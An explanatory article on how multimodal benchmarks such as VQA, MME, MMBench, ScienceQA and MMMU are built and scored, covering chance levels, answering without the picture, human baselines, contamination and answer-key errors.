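# What general multimodal benchmarks such as ScienceQA and MMMU measure, and what they leave untested

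## What is a test of picture understanding, and how is it scored?

A multimodal benchmark is a fixed set of questions about pictures that researchers use to compare AI models. Two of the best known are ScienceQA (2022), which draws on school science, and MMMU (2023), which draws on college exams. Each item consists of a question, its picture, any answer options, and the answer counted as correct, called the answer key. The wrong options in a multiple-choice item are called distractors. A model's score is usually its accuracy, the share of items on which its answer matches the key.

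These tests evaluate vision-language models, AI models that take images and text as input and answer in text. Answering a written question about a given picture is called visual question answering, or VQA.

### From picture to answer

Most vision-language models share a design that *A Survey on Benchmarks of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes in three steps. A vision encoder compresses the picture into numerical features, each representing a patch of the image. A projector converts those features into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then receives the converted picture and the question as one sequence and writes its answer piece by piece, basing each piece on the picture, the question and what it has already written.

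The language model is also usually trained first. Developers take one that has already learned from a great deal of text, train the projector on pictures with captions, and then fine-tune the combined model on sample conversations about images. The part that writes the answer has therefore learned many facts and habits of phrasing before it is given any pictures, and it will produce an answer even when the picture is missing. This makes a correct answer weak evidence that the model used the picture, and much of the history of these tests consists of attempts to strengthen that evidence.

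### Free answers, and guessing without looking

*VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) set the pattern for later tests by asking open questions about ordinary photographs. Crowd workers wrote three questions about each of 204,721 photographs. They read a description of a smart robot that could already recognise objects, scenes and facial expressions, and had to stump it with questions any human could answer by looking at the photograph. Ten other people then answered each question in a brief phrase.

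Those ten answers served as the key. A model's answer earned full marks if at least three of the ten people had given exactly that answer, and a third of a mark for each person if fewer than three had. Suppose seven people called a wall "white", two "tan" and one "off-white". A model that answered "white" got full marks, one that answered "tan" got about two thirds of a mark, and one that answered "cream" got nothing. The exact score for "tan" was 0.6, because the researchers averaged over every group of nine people to keep machine and human scores comparable. The rule was easy to apply because 89% of answers were single words, but it counted synonyms such as "happy" and "joyful" as different answers.

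Agrawal and colleagues also tested how well people and models could answer without the picture. Crowd workers scored 83.3% when they saw it, 57.5% when they read a caption instead and 40.8% when they had only the question. Simple models scored between 48% and 50% without the picture, and the best model with it scored about 58%. Without the picture, the models did better than people because they had trained on hundreds of thousands of these questions with their answers and had learned what this crowd tended to say. For example, a model can answer "What color is the banana?" without the photograph if the answer is nearly always yellow.

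Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) showed in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that a model could often answer questions in the VQA dataset correctly without looking at the picture. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is". A model that answered "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a", without reading the rest, would score 87% on those questions. "Yes" was so often right because people wrote the questions while looking at the photograph and tended to ask about things that were in it, such as a clock tower.

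To fix this problem in VQA v2, the researchers showed a crowd worker each photograph and question along with 24 similar photographs, and asked for one where the same question made sense but had a different answer. The same question then appeared twice in the test with different correct answers, so a model that ignored the pictures would get at least one wrong. Workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions (photographs of non-yellow bananas, for example, are rare). In about 9% of the new pairs, the majority answer for the new photograph turned out to be the same as for the original.

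The model that had won the 2016 VQA competition still dropped from 60.4% to 54.2% on the balanced set, and from 81.2% to 70.4% on yes/no questions. After retraining on the balanced data it recovered to 59.1%, while a model that saw only the questions still scored 43.0%. Balancing reduced what a model could gain by guessing, but much of that gain remained. Goyal and colleagues also counted how often a model answered correctly for both pictures in a pair, a much harder test. One model with about 50% accuracy on the balanced set got both right for only 13.5% of the pairs.

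### What a percentage is worth

Both versions of VQA mainly tested free answers. Most later benchmarks are multiple-choice, which removes the synonym problem but makes it much easier to guess correctly. On a test of 100 items with four options each, a model that knows 40 answers and picks at random on the other 60 will get about 15 of those right by luck and score about 55. The chance level, the expected score from blind guessing alone, is 25% on this test.

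If a model can answer a share *k* of the items and picks at random on the rest, its expected score on a test with *n* options per item is *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*. Subtracting the chance level from the score and dividing by the difference between a perfect score and chance recovers the 40%: (55 − 25)/(100 − 25) = 40%. The same model would score about 70 on yes/no items and about 46 with ten options. Over 60 guesses, the number of correct answers will typically differ from the expected 15 by three or four, so a gap of a few points between two models on a test this small means little.

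This assumes that the model guesses blindly, which is optimistic. A model that can rule out two of the three distractors on every item it doesn't know will guess right on half of those items and score 70. Weak distractors can therefore raise a score about as much as real knowledge can. VQA also had a multiple-choice version, with 18 options, and Agrawal and colleagues took some of the distractors from people who had answered the question without seeing the picture. These make good distractors because they are the answers that common sense alone would suggest.

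### The broad suites of 2023

By 2023 vision-language models could hold a conversation about a picture, but many of their sensible replies were scored as wrong on VQA v2 because they didn't match its one-word answer keys. Three benchmark suites appeared in the middle of that year. Each tested many abilities and handled guessing in its own way.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) used only yes/no questions in *MME* because they found that models of the time struggled to follow multiple-choice instructions. Its 14 subtasks are divided into perception, such as identifying a landmark or counting objects, and what they called cognition, such as simple arithmetic or reading code from a photograph. Each picture has two questions, one whose correct answer is "yes" and one whose correct answer is "no". *MME* reports ordinary accuracy, where chance is 50%, and a stricter figure that credits a picture only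 if both answers are right, where chance is 25%. On counting, a model called mPLUG-Owl got exactly 50% by the ordinary measure and 0% by the strict one, the same scores a model would get by giving the same answer to every question.

MME then adds the two percentages, so each subtask has a maximum of 200 points and the ten perception subtasks together have a maximum of 2,000. Random guessing would earn about 750 of those points.

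Liu, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *MMBench*, collected multiple-choice items, most of them from the internet, covering 20 abilities. The 2024 revision has 3,217 items. They gave every item to several language models without its picture. If more than half of the models got it right, a person checked the item and removed it if it was unsuitable. They also asked each question several times with the options in rotated order and gave credit only if the model was right every time. In their example, the picture shows four apples and the options are 4, 3, 2 and 1. The model is right in three of the four orderings, so it fails the item. This rule lowers the chance of passing a four-option item by random guessing from one in four to one in 256.

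With the rotation, GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading vision-language model, lost 10.8 points. OpenFlamingo v2 fell from 36.7% to 2.6%, so nearly all of its apparent ability had been luck or a bias toward certain answer letters. GPT-4 without pictures scored 2.9% on the finished test, but a low score was to be expected because GPT-4 was one of the models that had filtered the items. A newer language model might do better.

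Liu and colleagues also showed that scores depend heavily on the language model and on how the scorer reads replies, neither of which has much to do with visual ability. They compared two versions of LLaVA that had the same vision encoder and picture training but different language models, and the stronger language model raised the overall score from 66.9% to 72.3%. Many models answered in loose sentences instead of giving a letter, and a simple matching rule could not always tell which option they meant. When GPT-4 read the replies that the rule could not match, VisualGLM's score rose by 23 points. Refusals also affect scores. Of the questions that GPT-4V declined to answer, 74% asked it to recognise celebrities. Its refusal to do so very likely explains why it scored 0% on MME's celebrity subtask, where random guessing would average 50%.

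The third suite, *SEED-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), was designed to be large, with 19,242 four-option items on images and short videos. For the images, the researchers used other models to turn each picture into captions, object descriptions and transcribed text, then had ChatGPT or GPT-4 use that text to write a question, a correct option and three similar distractors. They removed items that language models could answer without the picture, and human annotators chose the final correct answers. To avoid interpreting free-form replies, the researchers computed the probability that the model being tested assigned to each option and took the most probable one as its answer. Three language models without pictures scored between 26.8% and 28.5%, close to the 25% chance level, and the best vision-language model reached 53.4%. The method scales well, but its image questions can only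 cover what the captioning models described, which was mostly objects and their attributes.

Exam-style tests such as MMMU came next. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025) describes the history of these tests as a cycle in which researchers write a hard test, models soon master it, and researchers write a harder one. Each round ends in saturation, when nearly all current models solve an item, so it no longer separates them. The paper reports that the newer reasoning benchmarks are also saturating quickly with models such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The scores above are therefore dated, and they show how the tests behave rather than what models can do today. The tests are still in use. *Mitigating Mask Prior Drift and Positional Attention Collapse* (2026) lists MME, MMBench and MMMU among its benchmarks, and *Test-Time Latent Computation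 to Improve Visual Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports MME scores.

### Whose score is the human baseline?

Papers often compare a model's accuracy with a human baseline, the score of people who took the same test. An early example is the 83.3% that crowd workers scored on VQA. The answer key came from other crowd workers, so this figure measures how often crowd workers chose the same words. They agreed on 95.8% of yes/no questions but only 72.7% of questions whose answers were neither yes/no nor a number. A model that scores above 83.3% may have learned which words crowd workers tend to use without interpreting the images any better than a person does.

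A comparison with human performance also depends on who the people are. Agrawal and colleagues asked workers how old someone would have to be to answer each question. The workers thought that a three- or four-year-old could answer 15.3% of the questions and that 5.5% needed an adult. One of the adult questions was whether a wall showed a Flemish bricklaying pattern, which a bricklayer would find easy but many other adults would have to guess. From these ratings, the researchers estimated that their best model performed like a 4.74-year-old child. No child had taken the test, though, and the ages were the workers' impressions, as the researchers pointed out. The problem is greater for college-level questions, because a chemistry student and an art student will do very differently on the same diagram. Anyone who claims that a model has reached "human level" needs to say who the humans were,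 how many there were and whether they could look things up.

### Three levels of understanding a picture

An accuracy score also doesn't indicate what kind of understanding an item requires. The art historian Erwin Panofsky offered a useful scale with three levels, first in a 1931 lecture and again in *Studies in Iconology* (1939). His example, quoted by Konečný (2021) in *On the Construction and Sources of Erwin Panofsky's Iconology*, is an acquaintance who lifts his hat on the street. At the first level, an observer sees a man removing a hat and may sense his mood from the way he does it. At the second, the observer knows that lifting a hat is a greeting, which is a Western convention. At the third, an experienced observer can infer something about the man's whole personality from the gesture. Konečný shows that the three levels come from the sociologist Karl Mannheim and that the hat example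 appears in a 1908 book on Michelangelo.

Panofsky applied the scheme to art in a passage reproduced in *Excerpts from 1997 Meaning in the Visual Arts*, on the website Critique of Archaeological Reason. At the first level, Leonardo's fresco shows thirteen men around a dinner table. At the second, it represents the Last Supper. At the third, it is evidence of something beyond itself, such as Leonardo's personality or the civilisation of the Italian High Renaissance. The levels build on one another. Panofsky noted that a man with a knife is by convention Saint Bartholomew, so a viewer who mistakes a corkscrew for a knife would misidentify the man.

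A political cartoon works the same way. One in an American newspaper might show an elephant and a donkey sitting on a branch, each cheerfully sawing through it on the side nearest the trunk.

- **What is shown:** two animals, two saws, a branch that is about to fall. The cheerfulness belongs here too, since Panofsky placed the mood of a pose or gesture at the first level.
- **What conventional subject it depicts:** the elephant stands for the Republican Party and the donkey for the Democratic Party. An item that asked which parties these are would be a culture-specific item, one that nobody can answer without knowing a particular culture, however good their English.
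- **What it means in its culture:** the drawing takes for granted that readers are tired of both parties and that a newspaper may mock them equally.

A picture's implied meaning is what it is meant to convey beyond the things it shows. In this cartoon, the implied meaning is the cartoonist's point that the two parties are destroying what holds them both up. To understand it, a reader needs the symbols from the second level and some sense of the political mood from the third.

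The answer key gets harder to write at each level. Anyone can count the animals, and what the elephant stands for can be looked up in a reference book. The third level has no such source, and even the artist can't always help, because Panofsky held that this kind of meaning is often unknown to the person who made the picture. To write a question at this level, a test-maker has to choose an interpretation and find out how many other people share it.

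## What does ScienceQA ask, and what does a high score on it show?

Lu, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Learn to Explain*, built ScienceQA from school questions. Textbooks have already settled the answers to such questions, so a test-maker doesn't have to choose an interpretation. The researchers downloaded problems from IXL Learning, an online learning platform for schoolchildren, and removed duplicates, faulty items and questions with only one option. Where a problem had several correct answers, they kept one. They also shuffled the options so that position gave no clue to the right answer.

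ScienceQA has 21,208 multiple-choice items in three subjects: natural science, social science and "language science", which covers topics such as grammar, vocabulary and writing. The subjects are divided into 26 topics, 127 categories and 379 skills, some as narrow as identifying the countries of Africa. The items range from grade 1 to grade 12, but 82% belong to grades 3 to 8, which American children attend between the ages of about 8 and 14, and only about 10% belong to high school.

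Of the items, 52.1% have two options, 23.9% have three, 23.1% have four and fewer than 1% have five. Random guessing therefore scores high. Lu and colleagues got 39.83% on the test items this way.

ScienceQA splits its 21,208 items at random into 12,726 for training, 4,241 for tuning (the validation split) and 4,241 for the final test. The items contain only 9,122 different questions, so each wording appears more than twice on average, with a different picture, passage or set of options, and the copies can fall in both the training and test sets. Training therefore exposes a model to the wording of many test questions.

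### Half of the items have no picture

ScienceQA has a reputation as a test of picture understanding, but only 48.7% of its items have a picture. A text passage accompanies 48.2%, and 30.8% have both. The published version of Lu and colleagues also gives the counts for items with only one of the two, or neither:

| What comes with the question | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Picture and text passage | 6,532 | 30.8% |
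| Picture only | 3,800 | 17.9% |
| Text passage only | 3,688 | 17.4% |
| Neither | 7,188 | 33.9% |

One item from the last row requires choosing which of two sentences about a cat's eyes uses a metaphor. A language model that has never processed an image is at no disadvantage on such items. Among the items with pictures, about 7,400 show diagrams, such as maps and graphs, and about 3,000 show natural images.

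Most items also come with a worked solution made up of a lecture and an explanation. The lecture (83.9% of items) gives general background for a class of problems and averages 125 words. The explanation (90.5%) gives the specific reason the answer is right and averages 48 words. Nearly 18,000 items share only 261 different lectures, or about 68 items per lecture, which is another sign of how similar the items are.

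### What an item requires

The paper's first example shows a baby opening a cabinet. The passage explains that she wants to know what is inside, that her hand applies a force to the door and that the door opens. The question is which type of force opens it, and the options are "pull" and "push".

- **Perception:** find the hand and the door, and see that the door is moving toward the baby.
- **Knowledge:** a pull is a force directed toward whatever is pulling, and a push is directed away from it.
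- **Reasoning:** the force points toward the baby's hand, so it is a pull.

The passage gives most of the information needed to answer. Cabinet doors normally open outward, so anyone who has used one can answer "pull" without seeing the photograph, which only illustrates the question.

Another item shows a graph of average monthly rainfall in Christchurch, New Zealand. The question is which month is the wettest on average, and the options are April, December and May. The accompanying text is just an instruction to use the graph.

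- **Perception:** find the three months on the graph and read off their values.
- **Knowledge:** "wettest" means the most rain, and the graph shows rain per month.
- **Reasoning:** compare the three values and choose the largest, which is May.

Nearly all the difficulty in this question is in reading the graph. Answering requires little background knowledge and only a comparison of three numbers, but without the graph a person would have to know Christchurch's climate or guess.

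A model can answer some ScienceQA questions without the picture. In one second-grade question on Hugging Face's *ScienceQA* dataset page, pupils must pick the northernmost of West Virginia, Louisiana, Arizona and Oklahoma. The question is meant to teach them to read compass directions on a map, but a model that has learned from text where West Virginia is doesn't need the map.

### The experiment the dataset was built for

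Lu and colleagues wanted to find out whether models answer better when they write out their reasoning, a technique called chain of thought. They therefore included the lectures and explanations as examples of reasoning for a model to imitate.

The researchers mainly tested GPT-3, then one of OpenAI's strongest language models. GPT-3 accepts only text, so they ran every picture through a captioning program and gave the model the short caption instead. Each prompt began with two solved items from the training split, followed by the test item. In one version, the solved items showed only the answer. In the other, they showed the answer followed by the lecture and the explanation, and GPT-3 answered in the same format.

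GPT-3 scored 73.97% with answers only and 75.17% with written reasoning, a difference of about 50 correct answers out of 4,241. UnifiedQA, a much smaller question-answering model, scored 70.12% when trained on the training split to produce only answers, and 74.11% when trained to produce the lecture and explanation as well. The version trained with lectures and explanations needed only 40% of the training data to match the answer-only version.

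In this design, GPT-3 gave its answer before its explanation, so the explanation could not have affected the answer. When the researchers reversed the order on 1,000 test items, GPT-3's accuracy fell from 73.6% to 55.4%. They attributed the drop mainly to GPT-3 stopping early or running out of space before it reached an answer.

In *Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) later trained a small text-only model on ScienceQA. It scored 81.63% when it answered directly and 69.32% when it reasoned first. Its outputs always stayed under the length limit, so a lack of space did not cause the drop. The researchers then split the task into two steps, reasoning and answering, and examined 50 of the wrong answers. In 56% of them, the model had made up facts in its reasoning. On an item about two magnets, for example, it wrote that south pole faced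 south pole and concluded that the magnets would repel, but the picture showed a north pole facing a south pole.

Lu and colleagues also put the human-written lecture and explanation into GPT-3's prompt, and its score rose to 94.13%. They took this as a measure of how much a model could gain by generating correct explanations, but it seems to overstate the gain because an explanation often states the answer. For example, the explanation for the baby and the cabinet ends by calling the force a pull. When GPT-3 got only the lecture, which holds the general science but not the solution, it scored 73.59%, no better than without the lecture. GPT-3 probably had most of the school science already. It lacked the facts of the particular question, many of which were in the pictures.

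### How a model without sight could score 75%

Random guessing accounts for a good part of the score. If the chance level of about 40% is taken out with the same correction as for any multiple-choice test, GPT-3's 75.17% corresponds to knowing roughly 59% of the answers. (This is approximate, since the number of options varies.)

GPT-3 also did better on items without pictures. It scored 67.43% on items with pictures, which implies about 82% on the rest. Even 67.43% is far above chance, and the captions can't explain much of it. The caption for the Christchurch graph described "a series of photographs showing a variety of colorful objects". GPT-3 answered December and supported this with rainfall figures for all three months, each to a tenth of a millimetre, none of which could have come from the graph. In another item, pupils had to decide whether an advertisement appealed to reason, character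 or emotion. The caption mentioned only a black dog in front of a fence. GPT-3 correctly chose emotion, and its answer counts as fully correct in the accuracy score even though its explanation could have fitted almost any advertisement.

The rest comes from what surrounds the picture. The passage may describe the scene, as it does for the baby, general knowledge may be enough, as it is for the four states, and the answer options can help. Lu and colleagues trained a vision model called Top-Down on different parts of each item. It scored about 39.9%, no better than chance, with only the question or only the picture, and they concluded that the dataset was robust. But it scored 54.44% with the question and options alone, and adding the picture and passage raised that only to 59.02%.

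Models that took images as input did worse than GPT-3. The best of those that Lu and colleagues trained, VisualBERT, scored 61.87% overall and 62.17% on the items with pictures. In 2022, knowledge learned from text helped more on this test than the models' ability to process images. Researchers have since had people label which ScienceQA items require the picture.

### Who scored 88.40%?

The human baseline of 88.40% is the average score of workers with at least a high school degree on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker answered ten test questions mixed with five training questions that served as an entrance exam, and the researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than four of those five right. Three workers answered each question.

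The researchers paid workers $0.50 for a set of 15 questions and calculated this as $6 an hour by assuming three questions a minute. That pace allows 20 seconds per question, including time to read any passage and study any graph. The workers scored 91.59% on questions from grades 1 to 6 and 82.42% on those from grades 7 to 12. The baseline therefore shows how adults do when they answer school questions quickly for little money. Science teachers, or the same workers with more time, would very likely have scored higher.

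### Passing the human score

People's 2022 lead over models lasted less than a year. In February 2023 Zhang and colleagues introduced Multimodal-CoT, which combined a language model with features extracted from the pictures and scored 90.45%. It had 738 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), less than a two-hundredth as many as GPT-3. Two months later *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) presented LLaVA, a vision-language model that scored 90.92%. That July, *SCITUNE* (2023) reported 90.03% for another vision-language model. Other trained models have since passed 96%.

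| | Saw the pictures | Trained on ScienceQA | All items | Items with a picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | no | no | 39.83% | 40.08% |
| VisualBERT | yes | yes | 61.87% | 62.17% |
| GPT-3 | captions only | no | 75.17% | 67.43% |
| GPT-4, text only | no | no | 82.69% | 70.75% |
| Multimodal-CoT | yes | yes | 90.45% | 88.25% |
| LLaVA | yes | yes | 90.92% | 88.00% |
| Online workers | yes | no | 88.40% | 87.50% |

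The three models that beat the workers had all trained on ScienceQA's training split, going through it up to 20 times, whereas the workers had seen only a handful of items. Zhang and colleagues report that training on the dataset raised the score of InstructBLIP, another vision-language model, from 60.50% to 90.70% on the items with pictures. Their own model's skill did not carry over to MMMU, a college-level test. It scored 28.7% there without further training, about the same as other small models of the time and half of GPT-4V's 56.8%.

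Without picture features, the large version of Multimodal-CoT scored 83.97%, about six and a half points lower than with them. So a small model trained on similar items came within five points of the human score without access to the pictures. Zhang and colleagues sorted 50 of the full model's remaining errors and classed 80% as commonsense mistakes, which included misreading maps and miscounting objects.

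In an experiment in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, whenever LLaVA and a text-only GPT-4 disagreed, GPT-4 received both answers and made the final choice. This raised the score to 92.53% overall, and even on questions with pictures it rose from 88.00% to 88.99%. The paper explains that some of those questions don't require the image, so GPT-4 could correct LLaVA's mistakes without seeing it.

### How researchers use it now

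ScienceQA remains popular, and the paper by Lu and colleagues is among the 15 most cited from the 2022 NeurIPS conference. Its role has changed, though. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) included it among 12 benchmarks for LLaVA-1.5, to test how well the model handled science questions without special training on them. *Cantor* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also used no special training. It had Google's Gemini plan how to solve each problem and then act as several specialists, which raised accuracy by 4.11 points.

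Others drop the items that have no picture. *Cambrian-1* (2024) lists this subset as SQA-I, and *Inverse-LLaVA* (2025) calls it ScienceQA-IMG. Scores on the subset and the whole test are not comparable, so a reader has to check which one a paper reports. The subset also only partly solves the problem, because it keeps items like the baby and the cabinet, where the picture hardly matters. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (Palacios, Basile and colleagues, 2026) used ScienceQA, MMBench and MME to find the layer of a vision-language model at which the correct answer becomes readable.

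ScienceQA is also used as training data. *FineVision* (2025), a large open collection for training vision-language models, contains two subsets drawn from it, with 4,976 and 19,208 samples. The second is larger than the official training split of 12,726 items, so it must repeat or rework some items, or include some from the validation or test splits. Unless developers have checked for overlap, a high ScienceQA score from a model trained on such data may come partly from having seen test questions in training.

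## What does MMMU ask, and how was it built?

Most ScienceQA questions are at elementary or middle school level. Yue, Ni and colleagues (2023) wanted harder questions for *MMMU* because their target was "Expert AGI". The phrase comes from a proposed scale of artificial general intelligence, on which a system counts as expert once it reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults in a broad range of tasks. The researchers started from college exams because these test people who are becoming skilled in a subject.

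MMMU has 11,550 items in six disciplines, divided into 30 subjects and 183 subfields. Every item includes at least one image, whereas about half of ScienceQA's items have none.

### Collecting and checking the questions

The researchers chose subjects from common university majors, keeping those in which pictures regularly carry useful information. They dropped law and linguistics because they couldn't find enough picture questions. More than 50 university students, including some of the researchers, then gathered questions in their own majors from textbooks, quizzes and websites, and wrote new ones where necessary. The researchers contributed about a third of the questions.

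Each question had to include a picture, be in English (other groups have since made versions in other languages), be at college level, and have either one correct option or a short answer. To guard against contamination, the leak of test questions into training data, the collectors also looked for questions whose answers were printed separately, such as at the back of a textbook. This lowers the risk but can't remove it, since a developer who trains on a whole textbook also trains on the answers at the back.

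This produced about 13,000 questions. The researchers looked for duplicates by comparing wording and web addresses, and corrected formatting and typos. They then rated every question as very easy, easy, medium or hard, and removed the very easy ones, about 10%. Of the rest, 28% are easy, 45% medium and 27% hard.

MMMU's "college-level" label is loose. One geometry question shows a circle with two parallel chords that cut off arcs of 104 and 168 degrees, and asks for the size of one of the two equal arcs between them. This is a secondary school exercise, and the answer is (360 − 104 − 168)/2 = 44 degrees. Another question asks for the area of a logo on a grid, which a pupil can find by cutting the logo into five squares.

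MMMU has three parts:

- **Development:** 150 items, five per subject, that researchers can give to a model as worked examples.
- **Validation:** 900 items, 30 per subject, for tuning.
- **Test:** 10,500 items, spread unevenly over the subjects.

The researchers kept the test answers private at first. Starting in December 2023, developers could submit their models' answers to a scoring server, which the researchers announced on their project page, *A Massive Multi-discipline Multimodal Understanding and Reasoning Benchmark for Expert AGI*. The researchers released the test answers in February 2026, according to the *MMMU* entry on the site Awesome Papers, so newer models may have trained on them.

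Many published scores are based only on the validation items. In the researchers' results, for example, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus have a validation score but no test score. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MMMU_DEV_VAL* database holds 253 sets of recorded answers to the 1,050 development and validation items. With only 900 validation items, luck can move a score of around 56% by about three points in either direction.

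About 94% of the items are multiple-choice, and the other 689 are open questions with short answers, often numbers. Random guessing scored 23.9% on the test items. The researchers count 30 types of picture, but a few types dominate. In the test set, 3,184 items have diagrams and 2,267 have tables, but only 770 have photographs, 131 have comics or cartoons, and 10 have advertisements.

### What "expert-level" means

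Yue, Ni and colleagues designed MMMU to test perception, knowledge and reasoning. In the conference version of *MMMU* (2024), knowledge covers expertise in the subject as well as knowledge of the world, of language and of visual conventions. Reasoning can be logical, spatial, mathematical or common sense.

The MMMU paper illustrates expert-level perception with a breast MRI question. It shows three scans of the same patient, each made with a different technique, and asks for the cause of "the finding" in the left breast. The options are an imaging artifact, a hematoma (a pool of clotted blood), fat necrosis (dead fatty tissue) and a silicone granuloma (a lump that forms around leaked silicone). The question doesn't say where the finding is or what it looks like. A radiologist spots it by knowing how a normal breast looks on each type of scan, while an untrained person with perfect eyesight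 sees only grey shapes. Because expert perception depends on a good deal of knowledge, it is hard to tell whether a model that gets such a question wrong lacks perception or knowledge.

### Four items up close

A calculus item, which the researchers rated easy, shows two curves, *f* and *g*, that enclose a region R. The question is which integral gives the area of R. The options are *f* − *g* or *g* − *f*, each integrated from 0 to 1.5 or from 0 to 2. The picture shows which curve is higher and where the curves cross, but the reader has to know that the area between them is the integral of the upper curve minus the lower one, up to the point where they meet.

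OpenAI's GPT-4V correctly chose *f* − *g* from 0 to 1.5 without reading 1.5 off the graph. The options offered only 1.5 and 2 as upper limits, so it could pick the right one by judging that the curves cross somewhere before 2.

One clinical medicine question pairs a chest X-ray with text describing the patient as a post-mature newborn, meaning a baby born late. The task is to choose the most likely of four lung conditions. The correct answer, meconium aspiration syndrome, can be reached by knowing what each condition looks like on an X-ray, or by knowing that babies born late are more likely to pass their first stool, called meconium, before birth and breathe it in. GPT-4V answered correctly, but its explanation relied on the late birth and included only what such an X-ray "might show". Because the text contains such a strong clue, a correct answer is poor evidence that a model can interpret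 X-rays.

The text gives no such help in a chemistry item that asks which of five pictured Lewis structures, drawings that show the electrons around atoms as dots and lines, are wrong. The options are only combinations of letters, such as "(a) and (d)", which is the correct answer. The reader must interpret the drawings and know how many electrons each atom should have around it and that ammonium chloride consists of separate ions. GPT-4V mistook a carbon atom in (a) for sulfur and accepted the drawing. It correctly rejected (d) and accepted (e), but no option listed (d) alone, so it answered "(d) and (e)".

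A history item shows a political cartoon and asks which role the United States "is seen as fulfilling": oppressor, imperialist, savior or isolationist. The cartoon contrasts its upper and lower halves to depict people as better off after the United States took control of them. The reader needs to know about American expansion and the arguments Americans made for it, and to recognise that the cartoonist agrees with those arguments. The keyed answer is "savior", and the researchers rated this item easy too.

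GPT-4V answered "imperialist". The researchers classified this as a perception error and added that the model held "some wrong political beliefs". A historian who saw every detail of the drawing could still give the same answer, since a cartoon that praises a country for taking over other nations is praising imperialism. Even the item's own explanation describes "imperialist" as tempting. The question is meant to be about the cartoonist's opinion, but "is seen as" doesn't specify by whom. It tests implied meaning, and its answer key depends on choosing one interpretation.

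Another cartoon item requires much less interpretation. The cartoon shows Hitler putting Austria into a bag, and the question is which event provides the context. The caption gives the year, 1938, so a reader who knows the dates can pick the Munich Conference, the only one of the four options that took place that year.

### Mistakes in the answer key

Yue and colleagues printed dozens of worked items in an appendix, and at least three contain contradictions. For a chart of the temperatures and pressures at which a substance is solid, liquid or gas, the answer key gives point 3, but the explanation gives point 8. For an abstract painting, the key gives "information systems on the Internet", but the explanation supports "consumerism and national identities". GPT-4V chose the key's answer both times, but the appendix marks it wrong. In an item about food poisoning at a wedding, GPT-4V chose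 "risk ratio" and the key gives "chi-square", but the appendix marks GPT-4V's answer correct.

Some of these may be slips in the appendix that don't affect the scored data. But the dataset itself also needed corrections, and its maintainers fixed the answer options of a psychology question as late as April 2026. A few wrong answer keys matter little when a model scores 56%, but more as scores approach 100%.

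### The first results

The researchers tested models without training them on MMMU or giving them solved examples. Their program searched each reply for the chosen option or the final number. If it found no valid answer to a multiple-choice item, it picked an option at random, so a model that refused to answer still got some right by luck. A missing answer to an open question counted as wrong.

GPT-4V scored 55.7% on the test set, which falls to about 42% after the correction for random guessing. The best freely downloadable models at the time of the first version, such as BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5, scored about 34%. In 2026, the top score listed on LLM Stats' *MMMU* page, which collects published scores, was 86.0%.

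| Discipline | Test items | BLIP-2 | GPT-4 without pictures | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art & Design | 1,163 | 49.2% | 32.9% | 65.3% |
| Business | 1,428 | 28.6% | 28.5% | 64.3% |
| Science | 2,426 | 27.3% | 30.6% | 48.4% |
| Health & Medicine | 1,752 | 33.7% | 41.3% | 63.5% |
| Humanities & Social Science | 947 | 51.5% | 53.0% | 76.3% |
| Tech & Engineering | 2,784 | 30.4% | 28.4% | 41.7% |
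| All | 10,500 | 34.0% | 33.8% | 55.7% |

Yue and colleagues attributed the differences in scores between disciplines to the type of picture and the amount of reasoning required. Art and humanities questions use more natural images, which are common in training data, and need less reasoning. This explanation fits the results for BLIP-2, which did little better than chance in business, science and engineering. It fits GPT-4V's results less well, since its scores in business and medicine were within two points of its score in art. Business questions often put their numbers in a table, and GPT-4V scored 61.8% on items with tables, while the five downloadable models in that comparison scored below 30%.

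Scores also varied widely within a discipline, which the averages don't show. In Art & Design, GPT-4V scored 80.5% in design but only 38.6% in music, where random guessing scored 31.7%. Its highest score in any subject was 89.3% in literature, but GPT-4 scored 82.1% there without any pictures.

GPT-4V, the best model of 2023, also had a smaller lead over BLIP-2 on harder questions. It scored 76.1% on easy items, 55.6% on medium ones and 31.2% on hard ones, while BLIP-2 scored 41.0%, 32.7% and 28.5%.

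### Replacing the picture with words

The researchers also tested whether language models could answer the questions with text in place of the pictures. They used FLAN-T5-XXL and Vicuna-13B, which some of the vision-language models in the study were built on. One version of the test added any text that a character-recognition program found in the picture, and another added a caption written by LLaVA-1.5.

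| | Question only | With text read from the picture | With a caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XXL | 31.2% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Vicuna-13B | 31.0% | 31.9% | 32.7% |

Yue and colleagues concluded that MMMU requires a model to interpret images and text together, but their evidence is thin. The captions came from LLaVA-1.5, which scored only 33.6% on MMMU with the pictures, so they probably left out much of what mattered. The two language models were weak as well, and the researchers did not test GPT-4 this way, though it might have made better use of the extra text. On literature questions, machine-read text raised FLAN-T5-XXL from 56.2% to 75.0%, presumably because many of those pictures contain writing. The experiment shows that poor descriptions add little for weak models, but not how well a strong model would do with good descriptions.

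Judging by the same scores, the early vision-language models gained little from the pictures. BLIP-2, which used FLAN-T5-XXL as its language model, scored 34.0% with the pictures, less than three points above FLAN-T5-XXL alone. GPT-4V scored about 22 points higher than GPT-4 without pictures, which means much of its score depended on them. The researchers later built a stricter version, MMMU-Pro, partly to remove questions that models can answer without the picture.

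### Why GPT-4V got items wrong

The researchers randomly sampled 150 of GPT-4V's errors and had people who knew the subjects identify the main cause of each.

| Cause | Share of 150 errors |
|---|---|
| Perception | 35% |
| Lack of knowledge | 29% |
| Reasoning | 26% |
| Misunderstood the text | 6% |
| Refused to answer | 3% |
| Mistake in the item or its key | 2% |
| Program misread the reply | 1% |

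(The shares add up to 102% because of rounding.)

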